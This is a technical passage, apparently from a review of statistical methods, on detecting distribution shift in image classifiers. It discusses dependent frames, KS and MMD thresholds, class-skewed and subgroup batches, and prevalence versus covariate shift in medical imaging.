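Longer clips add little to the effective sample size, because a clip counts as at most 1/r independent frames, however many it contains. At r = 0.5, that limit is two frames per clip, so ten clips count as at most 20 independent frames, even if the operator doubles the frame rate. Adding ten clips from other moments would double the effective sample size.

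A test that treats the 500 frames as independent raises far too many false alarms. The true standard deviation of the batch mean is √25.5, or about five, times as large as the test assumes. A test on the mean with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% would flag about 70% of these batches. (The KS threshold already contains a quantity that *Introduction to Randomness and Statistics* (2009) calls the "effective" sample size, nm/(n + m). That one only combines the sizes of the two samples and still assumes independence.)

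The correction is exact for the variance of a mean if the clips are equally long and independent of one another and r is the average correlation over all pairs of frames in a clip. It is only approximate for the KS test. The share of frames at or below a value z is also a mean, of ones and zeros, so the formula applies at each z separately. But the correlation between these ones and zeros differs from the correlation between the original values, and it changes with z. For normally distributed values with r = 0.5, it is about 0.33 at the median and 0.20 at the fifth percentile. The same 500 frames are therefore equivalent to 20 independent frames for estimating the mean, 29 at the median and 45 at the fifth percentile, so no single effective size gives the right KS threshold.

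The KS test still raises far too many false alarms in this example. Its threshold for 500 independent frames is 0.061, and the gap at the median alone exceeds that in about half of the batches. The actual false alarm rate is therefore at least about 50%, ten times the nominal rate.

Chicheportiche and Bouchaud (2011), in *Goodness-of-fit tests with dependent observations*, worked out the general case of comparing a series with a known distribution. They show that dependence multiplies the variance of the empirical cumulative distribution by a factor that sums the dependence over all time lags. This factor varies along the distribution, so no single threshold fits every column, and they find the right one for each by simulation. They checked this on 350 artificial series of 2,500 values each, all of which followed the hypothesised distribution. The standard KS test gave p-values that were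 much too small, while the adjusted test gave evenly spread ones, as a valid test should.

Successive values in those series were uncorrelated, but the size of the fluctuations persisted, so large values tended to follow large values of either sign. Finding no ordinary correlation between successive frames in a column therefore does not show that the KS threshold is valid.

The adjustment also requires a window much longer than the time over which observations stay correlated. Chicheportiche and Bouchaud estimated from 1,256 trading days of daily returns on 376 American stocks that the size of the fluctuations stays correlated for about 1,467 days, longer than the data cover. They note that a sample represents the long-run distribution only if it covers every market regime several times. For a street camera whose view is covered in snow for three months a year, a representative sample would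 take several years to collect.

### Why correcting for dependence is not enough

Shuffling, the usual way to set the MMD's threshold, also fails when frames are dependent. It scatters the frames of each clip over both groups, which makes the groups more alike than a real batch of clips and a reference set. The shuffled MMDs are then too small, which makes the threshold too low.

*A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions with Random Processes* (2016) measured this effect for a related kernel test, which looks for interactions between three series. Each value in the simulated series was a fixed multiple of the previous one plus noise. With 1,000 observations, the false alarm rate under shuffling became very large as the multiple increased, against a target of 5%. The wild bootstrap, an alternative to shuffling, kept the rate within the target.

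Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, developed this alternative for several kernel tests, including the MMD. It leaves every observation in place and gives it a random weight. The weights form a series of their own,

Wₜ = e^(−1/ℓ) Wₜ₋₁ + √(1 − e^(−2/ℓ)) εₜ,

where εₜ is fresh normally distributed noise and ℓ controls how slowly the weights change. Neighbouring frames get similar weights, so a run of similar frames still acts as a block. The detector centres the weights, recomputes the MMD with many such series and flags the batch if the original value exceeds 95% of the results.

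The engineer has to choose ℓ, and the method's guarantees hold only if dependence fades quickly enough. *A Kernel Two-sample Test for Dynamical Systems* (2020) notes that the standard measures of how fast dependence fades are difficult or even impossible to estimate. It proposes a measure based on the MMD that can be estimated from data.

Chwialkowski and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate of their test approaches the chosen level as the data grow. They also prove that the test is consistent, so with enough data it will still flag a batch with a different composition. In the day and night example, almost every 50-frame clip is entirely day or entirely night. For the share of daytime frames, r is therefore 1 and each clip counts as a single observation. Correctly allowing for dependence delays the alarm from about 46 frames to about 46 clips, or 2,300 frames. After that, the detector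 still flags the midsummer footage.

Independent frames can have the wrong composition too. If a hundred unconnected cameras each send one frame at noon, the images are independent, but none of them were taken at night. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data*, prove that taking one reading from each of many independent streams gives an independent sample if the reading times are also chosen at random. To match a training set that covers a year, an operator would have to spread those times over a year, which would make any warning far too late.

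Even unlimited readings from one stream in a time window may not reveal the underlying distribution. Hinder and colleagues show that, with more readings, the average over the window approaches the average of what that stream happened to do during that time. This can differ from the average of the underlying distribution, as when a camera records a foggy morning in a month that is usually clear. A longer window captures more variety but may include a real change in conditions, so it isn't a reliable solution.

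One experiment used a process that starts at +1 or −1 with equal probability and changes sign once, at a random moment. At any given time, half of the runs are at +1, so the distribution across runs never changes. Yet each run contains an obvious jump, and a standard kernel detector located it to within two samples every time. When the detector instead received one reading from each of many runs, it raised an alarm only for versions of the process whose distribution did change over time.

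Hinder and colleagues conclude that a monitor for a single stream should look for departures from an expected pattern, such as a trend or a regular cycle. Their method fits the expected pattern and checks the remainder for structure. On artificial data, it was the only method compared that could detect a cycle slipping out of phase. Like tests that condition on the time of day, it requires someone to specify in advance which patterns are normal.

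### Testing whether collection order matters

An engineer can check for this kind of sampling with the method in *Detecting Dataset Drift and Non-IID Sampling via k-Nearest Neighbors* (Cummings, Snorrason and Mueller, 2023), which tests whether items collected close together are more alike than items collected far apart. The method needs a single dataset in its original order and no reference set.

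The method finds the ten nearest neighbours of each item by comparing encodings, and records how many places apart the item and each neighbour are in the dataset. If order doesn't matter, these distances have the same distribution as the distances between randomly chosen pairs. For N items, the share of all pairs at most d places apart is

B(d) = Σ 2(N − j) / (N(N − 1)), summed over j = 1, …, d.

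The test statistic is the largest gap between this curve and the corresponding curve for the nearest neighbours. In a dataset of 1,000 images, about 19% of all pairs are within 100 places of each other. If 40% of the nearest-neighbour pairs are that close, the statistic is at least 0.21.

To get a p-value, the method shuffles the order of the dataset 25 times and recomputes the statistic each time. Shuffling is valid because the hypothesis being tested is that order doesn't matter. The neighbours stay the same, so each shuffle takes little compute. Counting the shuffles with a statistic at least as extreme as the original could not give a p-value below 1/26, or about 0.04, so the method fits a smooth curve to the 25 results. Very small p-values therefore depend on the tail of that curve and are best read as "small" rather than as precise probabilities.

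Cummings and colleagues first compared the method with two others on artificial sets of 1,000 two-dimensional points. In one set, the average drifted gradually. In another, the spread increased by half midway through. In the third, each point depended on the three before it while the overall distribution stayed roughly the same. They ran every method 50 times on each kind of data, both in the original order and shuffled.

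Only the nearest-neighbour method reliably distinguished ordered from shuffled data in all three cases. A standard test for correlation between successive values did very well on the dependent points but did poorly on the change in spread, where neighbouring points are hardly related. A method based on principal components was clearly useful only on the dependent points.

They then applied the method to CIFAR-10, using encodings from a ResNet-50 network that had already been trained. For 10,000 images in random order, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. The p-values were low in almost every run for each of three non-random arrangements:

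- 10,000 images sorted by class
- 5,000 images whose class frequencies changed gradually
- 2,500 images in random order except for a block of 250 aeroplanes in the middle

The last arrangement is the most relevant to a deployed camera, since only a tenth of the data was out of order. The method can also locate the problem by computing a similar statistic for each image, and a plot of these scores against position had a clear dip at the aeroplanes. However, the results appear as histograms of p-values, which do not show the shortest block the test can detect.

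If archived footage gives a low p-value, calibrating a detector on random batches from that archive would understate its false-positive rate in deployment. Calibrating on consecutive windows gives a more realistic estimate but requires a higher threshold.

The test cannot show whether an alarm is false, because it never compares the new data with the training set. If a camera with a cracked lens produced images in random order, the test would find nothing. A sequence of familiar scenes would give a low p-value even though the network handles all of them. The test also misses a batch that is uniform throughout, such as one that contains only trucks in no particular order. Shuffling a biased batch removes everything the test could detect but does not change the batch's composition, so the false alarm remains.

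## Test samples dominated by a few classes

A camera beside a motorway photographs mostly cars and trucks, and a specialist clinic mostly sees patients with one disease. Batches from such places over-represent a few classes, regardless of the order in which the images arrive. Whether a batch test raises an alarm depends mainly on how strong the skew is.

### How much skew sets off a batch test

Suppose ten equally common classes occupy separate ranges of values in one column of the encodings, and a batch of 100 images contains only the fifth class. At the top of that class's range, the cumulative distribution is 1 for the batch and 0.5 for the reference set, so the KS statistic D is 0.5. With a reference set of 10,000, the 5% threshold is about 0.14, so the detector flags every such batch. D is smallest for the fifth and sixth classes, because they lie in the middle, and rises to 0.9 for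 the first and tenth.

For any mix of classes, let πᵢ be the share of class i in the reference set, ρᵢ its share in the batch and Fᵢ(z) the cumulative distribution of its values in the column. Then

F_batch(z) − F_ref(z) = Σᵢ (ρᵢ − πᵢ) Fᵢ(z).

The gap is at most ½ Σᵢ |ρᵢ − πᵢ|. This bound is 0.9 for a batch with only one of the ten classes and 0.1 for a batch missing only one.

A detector that tests softmax outputs has one column per class. If the network is almost always right and confident, the column for trucks is near 1 for trucks and near 0 for everything else, so D in that column is the change in the share of trucks. The table shows how large a batch must be for this change to reach the Bonferroni-corrected threshold for ten columns, again with 10,000 reference images.

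| Batch | Largest change in a class's share | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of one class's images missing | 0.009 | no batch is large enough |
| Half of one class's images missing | 0.047 | about 1,540 |
| One class missing entirely | 0.10 | about 310 |
| One class makes up 40% | 0.30 | about 33 |
| Only one class present | 0.90 | about 4 |

*Failing Loudly* tested the kind of change shown in the first three rows by removing 10%, 50% or all of the images of one of ten classes. Based on the table, a KS test on softmax outputs should detect none of these changes at 200 images, only the complete removals (a third of the trials) at 500 and 1,000, and both the complete and half removals at 10,000. The measured detection rates at these four sample sizes were 7%, 33%, 40% and 70%.

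The same experiments included batches drawn from a single class, always combined with moderate rotations, shifts and zooms of some images. The softmax detector caught every such batch of 20 or more images. With the same image changes but a normal mix of classes, it caught 37% of 20-image batches, so most of the difference must come from the class skew.

Pullu and colleagues also repeated the class-removal tests, with 15 trials per dataset. At 1,000 images, the MMD detected the change in 60% of trials on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10. The two versions of the KS test, one on raw pixels and one on random projections of them, detected it in at most 27% and 13%. With up to 1,000 images, the pixel version's median p-value stayed at 0.39 or higher. It fell below 0.05 only at 10,000 images, and only when at least half of the class was missing.

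The KS tests did so badly partly because they compared pixel values instead of a classifier's outputs. Removing one class in ten shifts a pixel value's cumulative distribution by only 0.1 times the gap between that class and the rest. When the tests cover all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, the threshold at 1,000 images is about 0.08, so the gap would have to be 0.8 for a single pixel value, which is true of hardly any pixel in a photograph.

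The MMD also depends on how skewed the batch is. If d is the MMD between one class and the other nine, a batch without that class has an MMD of 0.1d from the reference set, and a batch of only that class has an MMD of 0.9d. The squared statistic is therefore 81 times as large for the single-class batch. The low detection rates for class removal are poor evidence that batch tests tolerate skewed classes, because removing one class is a mild skew and a motorway camera can easily produce severely skewed batches.

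### False-positive rates that differ between classes

For a detector that scores one image at a time, the overall false-positive rate depends on the class mix because it is a weighted average. If the detector wrongly flags a share rᵢ of class i, then

false-positive rate = Σᵢ ρᵢ rᵢ.

Suppose the detector flags 3% of the images in each of nine classes and 23% in the tenth. If the classes are equally common, the average is (9 × 3% + 23%) / 10 = 5%, the rate the engineer asked for. The rate rises to 13% if half of a batch comes from the tenth class, and to 23% if the whole batch does.

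These rates can differ because networks are more confident about some classes than others. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) plotted the highest logit for images that a CIFAR-10 network assigned to each class. The distributions differed between classes, so any single threshold rejected a larger share of images in some classes than in others.

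Their remedy is to give each class its own threshold:

1. Run the network on held-out in-distribution images and sort them by predicted class.
2. For each predicted class, choose the threshold that lets 95% of its images pass.
3. For a new image, find the predicted class and compare the image's score with the threshold for that class.

This requires no retraining and works with almost any score. Guarrera and colleagues tried it with seven trained classifiers and several detectors, including the highest logit, the energy and a nearest-neighbour distance between logits. For four of the classifiers, the table gives the highest false-positive rate they found in any predicted class.

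| Classifier's data | Classes | Highest logit, one threshold | Highest logit, class-wise | Nearest neighbours, one threshold | Nearest neighbours, class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (WideResNet) | 10 | 8.8% | 5.1% | 11.6% | 5.1% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 24.1% | 6.7% | 67.5% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (WideResNet) | 100 | 16.2% | 6.1% | 27.7% | 6.1% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 27.1% | 10.0% | not run | not run |

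The worst case was a one-class support vector machine, a detector that learns a boundary around the training data. With one threshold, it flagged 99.2% of the images in one predicted class of traffic signs.

To simulate changes in the class mix, Guarrera and colleagues drew 100,000 pairs of random mixes for the CIFAR-10 network, one for setting the threshold and one for testing it. With a single threshold, the overall false-positive rate typically differed from 5% by about one percentage point, and the gap grew as the two mixes differed more. In a second experiment, they multiplied the number of images in each class by random factors between 1 and 10. The false-positive rates with class-wise thresholds stayed almost constant.

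A single-class batch can shift the false-positive rate by more than the deviation of one percentage point suggests. The random mixes were spread evenly over all possible mixes of ten classes, so only about 2% of them give any class more than half of the images. The chance that any class gets more than 90% is about one in a hundred million. If every image in a batch fell into the worst predicted class, the false-positive rate would be 8.8% with the highest logit and 11.6% with nearest neighbours.

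### Where class-wise thresholds fall short

The near-perfect results partly reflect how Guarrera and colleagues measured them. For CIFAR-10, the class-wise rates had a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points. With about 1,000 test images per class, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.7 points on fresh images. The smaller spread suggests that they set and tested the thresholds on the same images.

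Fresh images would matter most for networks with many classes. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class. If an engineer sets each class's threshold from 50 images, chance alone will make the true false-positive rates vary by about three percentage points between classes. That is not much better than using a single threshold for all classes, which gave measured rates with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, including chance variation in the test. Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge that rare classes may have too few images for a meaningful threshold.

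A more basic weakness is that the detector doesn't have access to the true class, so it must use the network's prediction. Class-wise thresholds hold the false-positive rate constant among images the network labels as trucks. But a batch of actual trucks also includes some the network labels as cars. The detector applies the car threshold to these images, which tend to get low confidence.

Suppose that the network is always right about nine equally common classes but misclassifies 20% of the tenth, spreading its errors evenly over the other nine. Suppose also that the detector flags 40% of the misclassified images. Every predicted class has a false-positive rate of exactly 5%. In a batch from the tenth class, however, the detector flags

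0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%

of the images. For each of the other classes, the rate is about 4.2%. The published rates are for predicted classes, so they would not reveal this difference. An operator might welcome many of the extra alarms, since the network did get those images wrong, but they still make the alarm rate depend on the class mix.

Setting the threshold by predicted class also affects how well the detector catches out-of-distribution images, because the network assigns those images to classes too. When Guarrera and colleagues gave house-number photographs to a CIFAR-100 network, it put most of them in a single class. If that class has a lenient threshold, the detector will accept most of the photographs as in-distribution.

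Class-wise thresholds had a mixed effect on missed detections. With the highest logit as the detection score, they raised the average share of out-of-distribution images accepted from 39% to 42% for the CIFAR-10 WideResNet and from 57% to 65% for ImageNet, but lowered it from 73% to 71% for the CIFAR-100 WideResNet. Guarrera and colleagues consider the increase in missed detections slight, which is fair for CIFAR-10 but less so for ImageNet.

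Class-wise thresholds also rely on the images within each class being a fair sample of that class. If the detector flags trucks more often at night, a threshold calibrated on truck images from all hours will produce too many false alarms on a batch of truck images taken at night.

### Whether to ignore a changed class mix or report it

If an alarm means that the network's labels are unreliable, an alarm over a batch of familiar trucks is false. In medicine, though, researchers often want to know when the mix of classes changes. They call this change a prevalence shift, or label shift, when the distribution of images within each class stays the same. If all the classes were in the training data, a prevalence shift is sample bias in which an image's chance of selection depends only on its class. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns the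 detection of early cancer in the oesophagus, lists sample selection among the common causes of prevalence shift.

A change in the mix of classes can change how likely a given prediction is to be right, even if the network recognises each class as well as before. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of sick patients and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones. If half of the patients are sick, 89% of its positive results are right, but if only 4% are sick, that falls to 25%.

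In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested networks for 30 medical classification tasks on samples in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the least common one. As the imbalance grew, the networks' probabilities became less accurate, and decision thresholds tuned on balanced data no longer worked well. Without adjustment, accuracy differed from its value on the balanced test set by up to 18 percentage points.

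Godau and colleagues propose adjusting the logits for the class frequencies expected in use, which requires an estimate of those frequencies but no new labelled images. This reduced the error rate by an average of 25% on the 24 tasks with two classes. But when they reviewed 53 publications that used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibrating the network.

These results are a good reason to report a lasting change in the class mix, such as when a hospital starts to serve a different population. They are a weaker reason to report every skewed batch, because some mixes, such as a motorway camera's, may change again within minutes, before anyone could act on the alarm. Even when the change lasts, the right response is to recalibrate the network and re-estimate its accuracy, whereas unfamiliar inputs would call for distrusting its labels altogether. If a detector gives the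 same alarm in both cases, the operator can't tell from it which response is needed.

### Telling prevalence shift from covariate shift

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that correcting for a prevalence shift can badly distort a network's probabilities when the real cause is a covariate shift. The two can be confused because a new scanner, for instance, may change the network's outputs in much the same way as an increase in disease.

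Their method first checks for any shift at all. It runs KS tests on the classifier's softmax outputs and an MMD test on encodings from a second network, which learned from images without labels. If either kind of test finds a difference after the Bonferroni correction, the method looks for the cause:

1. Estimate the class mix of the batch from the classifier's outputs.
2. Resample the reference set so that it has the same mix.
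3. Repeat the MMD test. If the difference is no longer significant, the cause is a prevalence shift.
4. If a difference remains, there is a covariate shift. Repeat the KS tests on the outputs to see whether there is also a prevalence shift. If they found a difference before the resampling but no longer do, both kinds are present.

The first step has to work without labels. Let p(i | x) be the classifier's probability that image x belongs to class i, and let wᵢ be the unknown ratio of the class's share in the batch to its share in the reference set. The method searches for the ratios that come closest to satisfying

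πᵢ = average over the batch of [ p(i | x) / Σⱼ wⱼ p(j | x) ]

for every class. The denominator estimates how over-represented an image like x is in the batch, and dividing by it undoes the skew. The class's estimated share in the batch is then wᵢπᵢ. This works only if the classifier's probabilities are well calibrated and the images within each class have not changed.

Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, creating shifts by resampling the test images. With 500 images, it correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts on average. In a longer 2024 version of the study, which added another X-ray dataset, they reported 85% with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. For mixed shifts, they reported 85% with 1,000 images.

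The two tests responded to very different changes. The figures below are detection rates for 1,000 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish dataset in which about 4% of images show pneumonia.

| Change | KS on softmax outputs | MMD on encodings learned without labels |
|---|---|---|
| More cases of pneumonia | 100% | 65% |
| Different share of women | 5% | 100% |
| Different mix of scanners | 75% | 100% |

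An engineer who wants fewer alarms over skewed classes could therefore use encodings that a network learned without labels. This would only reduce the problem, since the MMD still detected 65% of the prevalence shifts. It would also make the detector more sensitive to changes in the mix of patients, which may be just as harmless.

A reviewer of the 2025 paper objected that, without labels, a change in the outputs could mean either a new class mix or a network that generalises poorly. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that they also use encodings for this reason. The reply is reasonable, but the estimate of the class mix still comes from the classifier. If a new scanner makes healthy lungs look diseased to the classifier, the method will overestimate the number of sick patients and resample the reference set to the wrong mix. The method should still detect from the encodings that something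 else has changed, but it may be wrong about whether the prevalence changed too. On PadChest, with 1,000 images, it correctly identified only about three quarters of the mixed shifts.

Resampling also requires enough reference images of the classes that dominate the batch. A reference set of 2,000 X-rays with 4% pneumonia contains only 80 pneumonia images. Matching a batch with 30% pneumonia without reusing images would shrink the reference set to about 267 images, which makes the test less sensitive.

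The method has no category for semantic shift. If a classifier trained on cats and dogs received a batch of foxes, resampling cats and dogs would probably not reproduce the foxes' encodings. The method would then correctly detect a shift but mislabel it as covariate shift.

Many of the covariate shifts in these experiments were biased samples of familiar images. In one PadChest test, the share of women fell from 51% to 25%, and in another, the share of images from one of the two scanners fell from 42% to 25%. The reference set included both sexes and both scanners, so the test batches contained nothing new. Matching the reference set's classes to those in the test batch would not remove these alarms, just as a reference set of trucks photographed at all hours would still differ from a batch of trucks photographed at night.

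## Test samples from one region of the learned representation

A batch of trucks photographed at night is biased by class and by hour, and a real batch may be biased in other ways that nobody has recorded. An experimenter can imitate such biases without labels or timestamps by selecting images according to their encodings:

1. Run a network on the held-out images and store the encodings.
2. Divide the encodings into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that tries to keep each encoding close to the mean of its cluster.
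3. Fill each batch with images from a single cluster.

All the images come from the held-out data, so each is in-distribution. Pooling the clusters would reproduce the ordinary test set, on which the engineer has already measured the network's accuracy.

### Why clustered batches are hard for a detector

Clustering selects images by their encodings, which the detector also compares, so the encodings always carry information about the selection. In contrast, the detector flagged the midsummer batch only because one column of the encodings happened to separate day from night.

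For a detector that compares means, k-means comes close to choosing the worst possible batches. Let s꜀ be the share of images in cluster c, μ꜀ their mean encoding and V꜀ the average squared distance of their encodings from that mean. If μ and V are the same two quantities for the whole set, then

V = Σ s꜀V꜀ + Σ s꜀‖μ꜀ − μ‖², summed over all clusters c.

The algorithm tries to minimize the first sum, which is the same as maximizing the second because V is fixed. The term ‖μ꜀ − μ‖² is the squared MMD, with a linear kernel, between the cluster and the whole set. So if k-means finds the best solution, which it doesn't always do, no other division into the same number of groups gives a larger average squared MMD. Kernel k-means does the same for other kernels.

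The KS test is just as vulnerable. If two clusters split one column at its median, all the values in a batch from one cluster lie on the same side and D is 0.50. Even with the Bonferroni correction for 32 columns, 15 images are enough to trigger an alarm.

The false-positive rate on clustered batches is closer to a worst case than to an estimate of the rate in deployment, because cameras and hospitals do not select images by their encodings.

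### How the encoder changes the result

Different encoders put different images close together. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct every pixel. Lighting and background affect many pixels, so its encodings may group dark images together, or images with a lot of sky. A classifier learns to separate its classes, so its encodings tend to cluster by class.

The same batch can therefore appear biased in one encoder's representation and random in another's. Suppose a batch of dusk images forms a cluster in an autoencoder's encodings but contains all ten classes in their usual proportions. If the classifier has learned to ignore lighting, the batch's classifier encodings have the same distribution as the reference set's, and a test on them would flag it no more often than a random batch. A batch of trucks in varied light and surroundings would stand out in the classifier's encodings and much less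 in the autoencoder's. Real encoders do not separate these properties so cleanly, because class and surroundings are correlated, as with trucks and roads.

For example, changing the share of women in the PadChest X-rays always set off the test on encodings learned without labels, but hardly ever set off the tests on the classifier's outputs. An experimenter who forms clusters with one encoder and runs the detector on encodings from another may therefore measure a low false-positive rate that would not hold for other ways of selecting test samples.

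### Batches from one hospital or group of patients

In medicine, a batch from one region of the representation may come from a single hospital, scanner or group of patients. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, call this a subgroup shift and define it as a change of distribution in which all the new images lie within the support of the original data. By this definition, it is the same as sample bias. Their example is a system that developers test on patients of all ages but hospitals use mostly on elderly patients.

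Koch and colleagues first showed that ODIN, a single-input detector, misses such a change. ODIN refines the maximum softmax probability by rescaling the logits and slightly altering each image to raise the network's confidence. The team trained one digit classifier on all of MNIST and another on MNIST without the digit 5, then tested both on only fives. They set ODIN's threshold so that 95% of in-distribution images passed.

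| Classifier's training data | Status of the fives | Fives flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine digits, without 5 | out-of-distribution | 80% | 0.96 |
| All ten digits | subgroup | 4% | 0.44 |

The two classifiers differed only in their training data. The second had learned to recognize fives, and the AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector scored fives as slightly more familiar than the average digit. Koch and colleagues found the same pattern with other shifts and other single-input detectors.

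They call this a fundamental limitation, which is slightly too strong. As in the earlier truck example, a detector's false alarms could in principle all fall on one subgroup. Here, that would require fives to be unusually difficult for the network, and they were not.

The second experiment tested whole batches, using MNIST and Camelyon17, a collection of lymph node slides from five hospitals. Koch and colleagues used a version of Camelyon17 from an existing benchmark, which divides the slides into small patches, about half of them showing tumour. They used roughly 284,000 patches for training and 101,000 for testing. They over-represented one subgroup by a factor of 5, 10 or 100. The subgroup was the digit 5 in MNIST and, in Camelyon17, one hospital where they had observed a drop in accuracy. If the factors are sampling weights, they raise the share of fives from 9% to about 33%, 50% and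 91%.

One of the two tests was the method from *Failing Loudly*, KS tests on the classifier's softmax outputs. The other was an MMD test with a learned kernel,

k(a, b) = [(1 − δ) g₁(f(a), f(b)) + δ] g₂(a, b),

where f is a small neural network, g₁ and g₂ are Gaussian kernels and δ is a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the kernel to make the MMD between two sets of training images as large as possible, one from the original data and one from the new source. The test then uses fresh images from both. The learned kernel detected the subgroup shifts reliably.

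### Detection rates by sample size

*Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to photographs of the retina and added a third test. This test trains a classifier to tell original images from new ones, then compares its average outputs on images from each source that it wasn't trained on. If the sources have the same distribution, the classifier has nothing to learn and the difference between the averages stays near zero. Shuffling the images between the sources gives the threshold for detecting a shift.

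The reference data were retinal photographs of diabetic patients, and each batch contained only one subgroup. The table gives the share of batches that each test flagged.

| Batch contains only | Test | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-quality photographs | Trained classifier | 0.16 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Learned kernel | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
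| Patients with other eye diseases | Trained classifier | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Learned kernel | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| One ethnic group | Trained classifier | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| | Learned kernel | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Women | Trained classifier | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| | Learned kernel | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

The KS tests on softmax outputs did well only on patients with other eye diseases, probably because those diseases change the network's grades. They failed completely on batches of women. In another experiment, half of the MNIST digits were partly covered by a rectangle, and each batch contained only these digits. The network's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 91.9%, but the KS tests' detection rate stayed low even with 500 images. A test on the network's outputs can therefore miss a subgroup on which the network does worse.

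The trained classifier needed many images from the new source to reach its high detection rates. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) repeated the experiment with less training data. With 1,000 training images, the detection rate for batches of 50 lower-quality photographs fell from 0.86 to 0.47. Batches of images from women went undetected even with 500 images per batch, and a detection rate of 0.79 required 30,000 training images, which a small clinic would take years to collect.

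All three tests detected rare ethnic groups more easily than common ones. The groups' shares of the reference data offer a simpler explanation than the one Koch and colleagues suggest, which is that a shift towards a rare group resembles an out-of-distribution shift. As with single-class batches, the MMD from the reference set is 1 − s times the MMD between the subgroup and everyone else, where s is the subgroup's share of the reference data. Latin American patients accounted for 69% of the training images and Asian patients for 6%, so the factors are 0.31 and 0.94. Even if both groups differed equally from everyone else, the Asian batch would have about three times the MMD of the Latin American batch. A rare group is therefore more likely to trigger an alarm, whether or not the network handles that group well.

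### The disagreement about alarms

Koch and colleagues regard the rates in the table as successes, with 1.00 being a perfect score. By the definitions of Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues, none of the images is out-of-distribution, so these are false-positive rates, and 1.00 means that the detector wrongly flagged every image.

The case for treating the alarms as false is that the network has learned from many similar images, so selecting some of them does not usually make it less accurate. The method that Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues use to estimate accuracy in service builds in a similar assumption. It computes

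accuracy = P(in-distribution) × A_in + P(out-of-distribution) × A_out,

where A_in and A_out are the network's accuracies on the two kinds of data. All in-distribution data share the single figure A_in. Torpmann-Hagen's doctoral thesis, summarised in UiT's *Thesis Defense* (2026), treats the degree to which a network can interpret an input's properties as "a noisy surrogate for correctness".

Koch and colleagues object that A_in is an average. A regulator approves a medical system because its accuracy on the validation population makes the benefits outweigh the risks. If a hospital uses the system mainly on one subgroup, that accuracy no longer describes its patients. The developers may not know the subgroup exists, because nobody recorded the property that defines it.

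Suppose a network is 95% accurate overall but only 70% accurate on a subgroup that makes up 5% of the data. Its accuracy on everyone else is

(0.95 − 0.05 × 0.70) / 0.95 = 96.3%.

The subgroup contributes 30% of all the errors, but an engineer can't see this from the overall figure alone. Among 100 patients from the subgroup, the network makes about 30 errors instead of the expected five. At a clinic where half of the patients belong to the subgroup, its accuracy is about 83%.

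A detector like the one Koch and colleagues propose compares the batch with the whole reference set and flags the batch if it contains enough images. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues compare the batch with only the most similar training data. Most of that data would come from the same subgroup, so their detector would probably accept the batch. Their formula would then estimate accuracy at 95%, 25 percentage points too high.

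The result changes if the data consist of 20 equally large and distinctive subgroups, of which only this one is weak. If one batch arrives from each, the detector that uses the whole reference set flags all 20. Nineteen of those alarms are for patients on whom the network is slightly more accurate than reported. The other detector flags none of the batches, which is correct for 19 of them, but it misses the batch from the weak subgroup, which matters most.

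### How often subgroups are weak

Weak subgroups were much more common in the data of Koch and colleagues than in that example. In the 2023 study, the tumour detector was 86.0% accurate overall, with these results by hospital:

| Hospital | Test patches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,104 | 92.6% |
| 1 | 8,412 | 83.0% |
| 2 | 16,777 | 88.9% |
| 3 | 32,243 | 92.5% |
| 4 | 30,964 | 75.9% |

The trained classifier detected batches from each hospital very reliably. The alarm would have warned of a real drop in accuracy at two of the five hospitals, but at the other three the network was more accurate than it was overall. Hospital 4 supplied almost a third of the test patches but had the lowest accuracy, which is strong evidence against assuming that a network is accurate wherever it has plenty of familiar data.

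The differences on the retinal photographs were smaller. The network chose the correct disease grade out of five for 86.8% of all cases, 84.5% of lower-quality photographs and 84.3% of patients with other eye diseases. Its accuracy for women was 87.9%, so the alarms over batches of women flagged a group on which it did slightly better than average.

Whether a subgroup counts as weak can also depend on the measure. Among the larger ethnic groups, Indian patients had the lowest grading accuracy, 81%. But the 2024 study found that the network caught 79% of the Indian patients who needed a referral, the highest share for any ethnic group. It caught 50% of the Native American patients who needed one, although this figure is rough because it comes from only 261 test images. A doctor cannot tell from an alarm about a change in the mix of patients which kind of error to expect.

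### When each side is right

The two sides have different uses in mind. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues want a detector that runs alongside the network and can trigger a fail-safe immediately. If it stops a traffic system whenever a batch contains mostly trucks, the operator will soon switch it off. Koch and colleagues envision a manufacturer who periodically compares data from hospitals with the validation data. After an alarm, the manufacturer investigates the cause and its consequences. Koch and colleagues accept that many shifts will need no correction.

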